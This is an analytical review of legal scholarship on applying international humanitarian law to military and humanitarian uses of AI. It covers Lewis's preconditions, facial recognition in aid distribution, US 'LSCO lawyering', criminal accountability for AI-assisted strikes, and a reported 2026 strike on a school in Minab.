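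### What people must be able to know and do

That work, a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, is mainly about how existing law can work when armed forces use AI. Lewis considered the "preconditions" for applying international law to such a use, meaning what people must first be able to know and do. He covered detention, aid and logistics as well as weapons. He noted that the US military was already using an AI-related program called DART to schedule the transport of troops and supplies during the Gulf War of 1990–91.

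Lewis started from the premise that humans must carry out the law's rules and cannot pass that task to a machine. He cited a 2016 Swiss working paper and the US Defense Department's law-of-war manual, which both treat people as the ones who must comply. Two governments' views cannot establish what all states believe, though the broad agreement on accountability at the UN talks lends his premise some support. Lewis mentioned the legal scholar Gregor Noll's more radical argument that law cannot govern algorithmic warfare at all, but did not try to rebut it. If Noll is right, meeting the preconditions would not be enough.

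Lewis set out eight preconditions for people acting for the state or international organization that uses the AI. He set out six for outsiders, such as foreign governments' lawyers and international judges, and five for those who apply the statute of the International Criminal Court.

Suppose an army plans to use software to rate how dangerous each civilian detainee is. Officials must first understand how the software performs in those circumstances, identify the applicable law and determine that the planned use would comply. The law of occupation, for instance, allows interning civilians only for "imperative reasons of security". The officials must then set any limits the law requires, such as forbidding anyone to detain a person based on the score alone. If an update changes how the software calculates scores, they must reconsider those limits.

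After using the software, officials must assess whether the use was lawful and whether the state is responsible for any breach. If it is, they must help carry out the consequences, which might include releasing detainees and paying compensation. Lewis argued that a state may be unable to respect the law if even one precondition is missing. On this view, accurate scores would not be enough if the officials did not know when the software was likely to fail.

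He required them to "sufficiently understand" the technology's performance and effects. This seems less demanding than understanding its inner workings, so a system that nobody could fully explain might still qualify after thorough testing in similar conditions. But Lewis did not specify how much understanding is sufficient, and a government in a hurry will probably accept less understanding than its critics would.

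Outsiders, by contrast, must be able to discover that a state used AI, attribute the use to that state and assess its legality. Lewis warned of a "double black box", in which military secrecy conceals technology that is already hard to understand. A foreign government might know that the army was holding one of its citizens but not that a score had contributed to the decision to detain them. Warring parties usually say little more than that they respect the law.

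The preconditions for outsiders would be the hardest to meet, because they seem to require much more disclosure than armed forces normally allow. Lewis did not identify a general duty to publish such information, and he did not address what might persuade governments to publish it. He also acknowledged that he had relied mostly on English-language materials, a significant limitation given the project's promised comparison of regions and countries.

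### Relying on AI to deliver aid

Aid organizations already use AI to assess needs, forecast displacement and plan deliveries. In a paper, Lewis and PILAC fellow Wiheba considered whether states could also rely on it for humanitarian activities that IHL regulates. They found relatively few public examples of states doing so extensively, but warned that pressure to adopt the technology could build quickly. Modirzadeh helped conceive and edit the paper, and the Swiss foreign ministry funded it.

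Lewis and Wiheba used the framework that Lewis and Sweeney had published the year before. Under this framework, carrying out a legal obligation involves mental work, such as assessing a need or making a judgment, as well as physical action. The person responsible must know what the obligation requires and intend in good faith to fulfill it. Lewis and Wiheba call doing the mental work in this way "cognitive agency". A person may use AI to help, as long as they keep enough of this agency.

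They recommend that officials identify the legal obligation and its humanitarian purpose, then the mental tasks the obligation involves. Officials would then establish what the AI would do in those tasks, whether relying on it would serve or undermine the purpose, and whether the responsible person could still exercise sufficient cognitive agency.

One of their two examples is facial recognition at places where displaced people collect aid. Some people are reportedly collecting twice while others get nothing. The state proposes an application that would compare each face with a database of registered recipients and report a match, a non-match or an uncertain result for an official to review. The UN was already using iris scans to distribute supplies to Syrian refugees in Jordan by 2016.

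The relevant obligation is to provide relief without "adverse distinction", meaning unlawful discrimination. Officials therefore have to identify who needs help and make sure that discrimination does not exclude anyone. Facial recognition can do only a small part of this. A match suggests that someone is registered but does not show need, and a family that fled too quickly to register may be the hungriest in the line.

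The application's role depends on how officials treat its results. A non-match is supposed to lead to a review. But if hundreds of people are waiting and the official routinely sends away those who don't match, the application's result in effect determines who gets food.

Scanning people who collect food might reduce duplicate collections and speed up distribution, but errors could affect some groups more than others. If the system wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 registered people, its overall error rate is 2 percent. But if 100 of those rejected belong to a minority of 1,000, the rate for that minority is 10 percent, against about 1 percent for everyone else. An official who saw only the overall rate would miss this difference. The state could also use the scans to find people to detain or attack, a particular danger when the government distributing the food is also fighting the war.

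Finally, the official must be able to recognize a doubtful rejection, overrule it and take responsibility for the result. This would be more realistic if officials promptly rechecked rejections, accepted other proof of identity and provided food in the meantime. Lewis and Wiheba do not prescribe such safeguards or decide whether the state may use the application. They warn that cognitive agency becomes especially difficult if officials cannot meaningfully review the results or ensure that people do not lose aid merely because the software fails to recognize them.

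### Do the papers answer enough?

A government lawyer advising on a purchase could read all four works without learning whether it was lawful. Lewis gave the 16 elements no legal force and qualified most of the preconditions with "arguably". He and Wiheba avoided categorical conclusions. The framework depends on "sufficient" agency, but the 2026 paper gives no way to measure it. A government could address each of the five considerations briefly and still adopt the tool it already wanted.

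Lewis offered a partial reply in a 2020 article for the *Moscow Journal of International Law*, suggesting that identifying the concepts needed to apply legal responsibility may help guide behavior and create wider agreement. The 2026 paper adds that different obligations, tools and circumstances may require different answers. If Lewis is right that people must carry out the law's obligations, a state cannot leave a required legal judgment entirely to software, or use a system whose effects none of its officials understand. A government that accepted this would have to give up some of the speed that makes military AI attractive.

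This reply is convincing for extreme cases, but less so for an official who has to review a recommendation in 20 seconds with partial information. Supporters and critics of that arrangement could both appeal to cognitive agency. The tool Lewis presented in Kyiv could help if it specified, for an obligation such as verifying a target, how much time and information the responsible person needs and when that person must refuse to act.

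## Military lawyers, fast wars and responsibility for AI-assisted attacks

Lewis's preconditions assume that officials have time to learn how a system performs and to overrule it. A group of American military lawyers is preparing for a war in which junior officers would have very little time. In *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, Modirzadeh (2025) calls their effort "LSCO lawyering", after the Pentagon's abbreviation for large-scale combat operations. The lawyers are trying to define how the law of war applies to fighting an equally powerful enemy, above all China, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Her title comes from a 2020 speech by Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the US Army's most senior lawyer.

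Modirzadeh began the research in 2023, when military lawyers she had long known started using a term she had not encountered in international law. She read doctrine, planning papers and articles in military journals, and spoke at length with serving and former legal advisers from American and allied forces. She does not name most of the people she spoke with, so readers can check only the written evidence, which her footnotes quote extensively. She set out to describe the lawyers' arguments and their likely effects, and deliberately did not judge whose reading of the law is correct.

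### The "CT hangover"

The lawyers believe that two decades of counterterrorism (CT) gave soldiers and the public a false idea of the law. A 2017 Army study had listed seventeen gaps in the force's ability to fight a conventional war. In "The Eighteenth Gap" (2021), Pede and Colonel Peter Hayden added another, between what the law of war requires and what people have come to expect. The lawyers call this legacy a "CT hangover". Among the habits that worry them are:

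- asking a higher commander for approval once expected civilian deaths pass a low threshold
- waiting for a lawyer to review a strike
- confirming a target through several independent sources
- giving up an attack because it cannot avoid killing civilians

American forces could accept such restrictions while they controlled the air and fought enemies who did not threaten the survival of the United States. They also wanted the support of local people. The lawyers complain that soldiers now mistake these policies for legal duties.

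In a 2025 article, two generals and a lieutenant colonel illustrated the problem with an imaginary officer, Major Casey. He can strike buildings, possibly apartments, that probably hold enemy weapons high on his target list. He has no lawyer with him, and his link to headquarters has been down for four hours. The strike might kill tens of civilians, or a hundred. Casey decides that it would be lawful but still hesitates, partly because he remembers the criticism of American strikes in Afghanistan. The three writers want to give officers the confidence to act. Modirzadeh notes that others may see his hesitation as the last chance for moral and legal reflection.

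The lawyers propose keeping the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions but reading each as narrowly as its wording allows. Junior officers would make more of the decisions, with less certainty about the target. The lawyers also want to change what civilians expect, and Pede urged his colleagues to "flood the zone" with articles explaining the law as they see it.

### The case for preparing this way

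The treaty wording gives the lawyers considerable support. Additional Protocol I requires "feasible" precautions. During the negotiations in the 1970s, delegates from the United States, West Germany and the Netherlands said "feasible" meant what was practically possible in the circumstances. Courts have also judged commanders on what they knew when they acted.

Planners expect conditions very different from those in Afghanistan: jammed communications, contested skies and, in one medical model, at least 3,000 casualties a day. An officer may have no drone footage to study and no lawyer to call. One Army trainer reported that brigades practicing for such a war routinely lost most of their combat power because they confused earlier policies with the law. A rule that soldiers can follow only with aircraft overhead and a working satellite link will protect few civilians once those are gone.

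The lawyers would still keep the bans on torture and deliberate attacks on civilians, and Modirzadeh accepts that they are acting in good faith. Some of her critics point out that she had herself warned against confusing policy with law in "Folk International Law".

Modirzadeh mainly objects to treating the legal minimum as all that anyone may expect. Some of the lawyers count national survival as part of the military advantage of an attack. Almost any number of civilian deaths could then seem acceptable, because losing the war would be worse. But proportionality concerns the "concrete and direct" advantage of a particular attack, and she warns that the lawyers' reasoning may confuse the rules on how to fight a war with those on when to start one. Some lawyers also argue that only the people involved in an attack can properly judge its legality, which would leave courts, journalists and even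 Congress with little ability to assess it.

The line between law and policy is also less clear than the lawyers suggest. Camilla Cooper, one of the writers Modirzadeh discusses, concedes that the law may require some of the counterterrorism-era steps whenever they are feasible. So a commander with time and a working drone may have a legal duty to check the target again, even though the practice began as policy.

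### Is it only prudent planning?

Some senior officials told Modirzadeh that the lawyers were overzealous outliers who were responding to demands for better plans in case of an all-out war. She replies that fringe ideas can become mainstream if instructors keep teaching them and officials write them into manuals. Legal advisers from Europe, Latin America and Africa already recognized phrases such as "legal maneuver space" from recent conversations with Americans.

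This shows that the vocabulary has spread, but a change in how forces fight would be stronger evidence. In the most concrete example in her article, which comes from training, Army lawyers in Europe asked for a high threshold of expected civilian casualties before a strike needed higher approval, and wanted the lowest possible level of command to be able to exceed it. She acknowledges that her section on the lawyers' future strategy is partly speculative. The "prudent planning" objection may therefore be right about the lawyers' motives, but it does not address her concern about the consequences.

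Other military lawyers told her none of this was new. Modirzadeh agrees that most of the legal arguments are old, but says they now have the backing of doctrine, command training and a growing part of the military legal establishment. She answers those who doubt that the United States will ever fight China by saying that the prospect of war is already changing how the armed forces teach and apply the law.

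Political events have strengthened Modirzadeh's case. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had written that America should "fight by its own rules", fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Pentagon leaders also decided to gut the center responsible for reducing civilian harm. She does not blame the LSCO lawyers for this and says few of them share Hegseth's disdain for international law, but she wonders whether they have contributed to something more radical than they intended.

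### What the article contains about AI

Modirzadeh says almost nothing about AI. The words "artificial intelligence" appear once, in a footnote quoting a letter to shareholders from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. She mentions autonomous weapons once, in a list of futuristic features of the expected battlefield. Neither subject comes up in her analysis of the targeting rules.

Modirzadeh returns to speed throughout the article. The Army wants its forces to move and think faster by 2035, and one retired general says the Pentagon is counting on making decisions faster than its enemy. Modirzadeh doesn't discuss whether software would help make those decisions.

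AI could both strengthen and weaken the lawyers' argument. An army that has to act quickly has a reason to let software choose targets. But if the same software can check a target against current maps and a list of schools in seconds, that check becomes feasible even in a fast war, and the law may require it. Jamming complicates both uses, because a unit cut off from its network may lose the data the software needs.

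### Does AI widen the accountability gap?

Criminal lawyers disagree about how much AI adds to the existing gap in accountability for civilian deaths. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so nobody may be guilty if an autonomous weapon kills civilians whom nobody meant to attack. In a 2023 article on the idea of "the human" in criticism of autonomous weapons, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubted that this gap was a good reason to reject the weapons. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle after mistaking it for an enemy tank is not a war criminal either, and neither is the operator of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Heller argued that the gap matters only if it is larger than the one with human soldiers, and he expected machines to misidentify targets less often because they do not panic or seek revenge.

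Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, replied in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). She argues that armed forces mostly combine people with machines, so comparing the two is misleading. Programmers decide what a system looks for, workers label its training data, and its output influences the officer who approves a strike. One source told the magazine +972 that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target that Israel's Lavender system had marked, mainly to check that the person was male. If such a strike kills the wrong man, it makes little sense to ask whether the error was human or artificial.

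Bo also questions whether these systems will be as accurate as promised. States have not agreed on an acceptable error rate, and nobody has good figures for human mistakes in targeting. A test on one set of data may not predict how a system will perform in a different town. Even a system that recognized objects perfectly would not thereby be judging whether an attack was proportionate.

The number of attacks matters too. If soldiers wrongly attack 10 of every 1,000 targets and a machine reduces that to 4, Heller's argument looks strong. But if the machine also lets the army attack 5,000 targets in the same period, the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 20.

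Bo does not think the existing gap is inevitable. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how an analyst can blame the commander for an unrealistic casualty estimate while the commander blames the analyst's information. Calling the result a "mistake" can then hide a failure of the whole system. Bo expects criminal law to rely more on omissions, such as a failure to supervise, and on whether a person could foresee the risk. But she warns against blaming the nearest operator, as investigators sometimes did with pilots after control of the aircraft had shifted to automated systems.

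Bo is more convincing about how armed forces use AI. But her doubts about comparing error rates make it hard to prove that AI has widened the gap, so she only partly answers Heller's challenge. Punishing people for taking risks could also go too far, since every attack carries some risk to civilians.

### Software as a subordinate

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy 2026) proposes that judges adapt two existing doctrines. Under the first, command responsibility, a commander can be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Scharf and Bazzy would treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate" and extend the commander's role to developers, procurement officers and operators. The second, accessory liability, holds a person responsible for helping with a crime. Under their version, someone who knowingly relied on AI in a way that made unlawful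 results more likely could be liable for the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator".

They prefer this to strict liability, which would not require proof of a guilty mind. An officer who kept using a target-recommendation tool after learning that it often confused shelters with weapons stores would be a good candidate for prosecution, but one who had no reason to suspect a fault would not.

The comparison with a subordinate is harder to defend. Software, unlike a soldier, has no intent, so it is unclear what crime the commander failed to prevent. Alessandra Spadaro rejected the comparison in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*. A procurement officer also has little control over a system once troops are using it. Defendants could also argue that the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The accessory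 proposal looks easier to apply because it focuses on what a person knew and did.

PILAC's researchers share Bo's concern about distributed control but rely less on criminal courts. Individual guilt was only one of the three axes in the 2016 report, and Lewis's later work starts with what the responsible people must be able to understand and decide before an attack. West Point's manual on AI in warfare is meant instead to state the applicable law. Officers may find stated rules easier to use than Lewis's open questions. But governments disagree about some of those rules, and LSCO lawyering shows why it matters who states them.

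### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175 (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). President Trump had publicly blamed Iran for the strike.

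The United States began investigating the strike in March and interviewed service members involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military delayed a review of the intelligence. Members of Congress pressed for the results in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

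The public explanation of the cause therefore rests on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's review, who told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, an AI targeting system, had recommended the site as a target. Maven grew out of the project that Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum had written about in 2017. Erfan's headline goes further than this evidence, since AI was one of several reported causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed it.

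David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision, EconoTimes reported. Even if he is right, overreliance on AI may have contributed to the deaths. Software can process an old image correctly but recommend a building that has since become a school, and a person can approve the recommendation without checking.

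The three axes of the 2016 report help identify which missing facts matter, though this application to Minab is not PILAC's. Under state responsibility, the central rule is that states must take feasible precautions to verify a target. If recent images were available and nobody looked at them, the United States probably breached this duty. A school does not move, so the LSCO argument about fleeting targets has little force here unless someone believed that a target inside was about to leave. A state that chooses to attack quickly can hardly use that speed as an excuse for not checking. Attribution to the United States would be simple if American forces fired the missiles, whichever company wrote the software. Iran would still need a court with jurisdiction, or an American government willing to pay compensation.

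Individual criminal responsibility would be harder to establish. Officers who honestly thought they were attacking a military site did not intend to attack children. The case would be different if someone knew the building was a school and approved the strike anyway. Under Bo's risk-based approach, prosecutors would also ask who knew the images were out of date. Scharf and Bazzy's proposal might reach officials who knew Maven relied on old data and let others keep using it. The UN mission's conclusion is serious but is not a conviction. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so a prosecution would probably depend on American military courts.

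Scrutiny governance can begin without either. Congress could ask how old the images were, what Maven displayed, and who reviewed its recommendation and for how long. It could also ask whether cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff had removed people who would have noticed the school.

The delay looks worse beside an earlier case in Modirzadeh's article. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The military had watched the target for hours and applied several safeguards, which failed. After the *New York Times* investigated, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks of the strike. Modirzadeh predicted that such inquiries and admissions might become rarer if the LSCO approach prevailed. Minab fits that prediction, although there is no public evidence that LSCO lawyers influenced the strike or the delay in releasing the findings.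 The Pentagon's records could show whether the person who approved the attack had a realistic chance of discovering that the building was a school.
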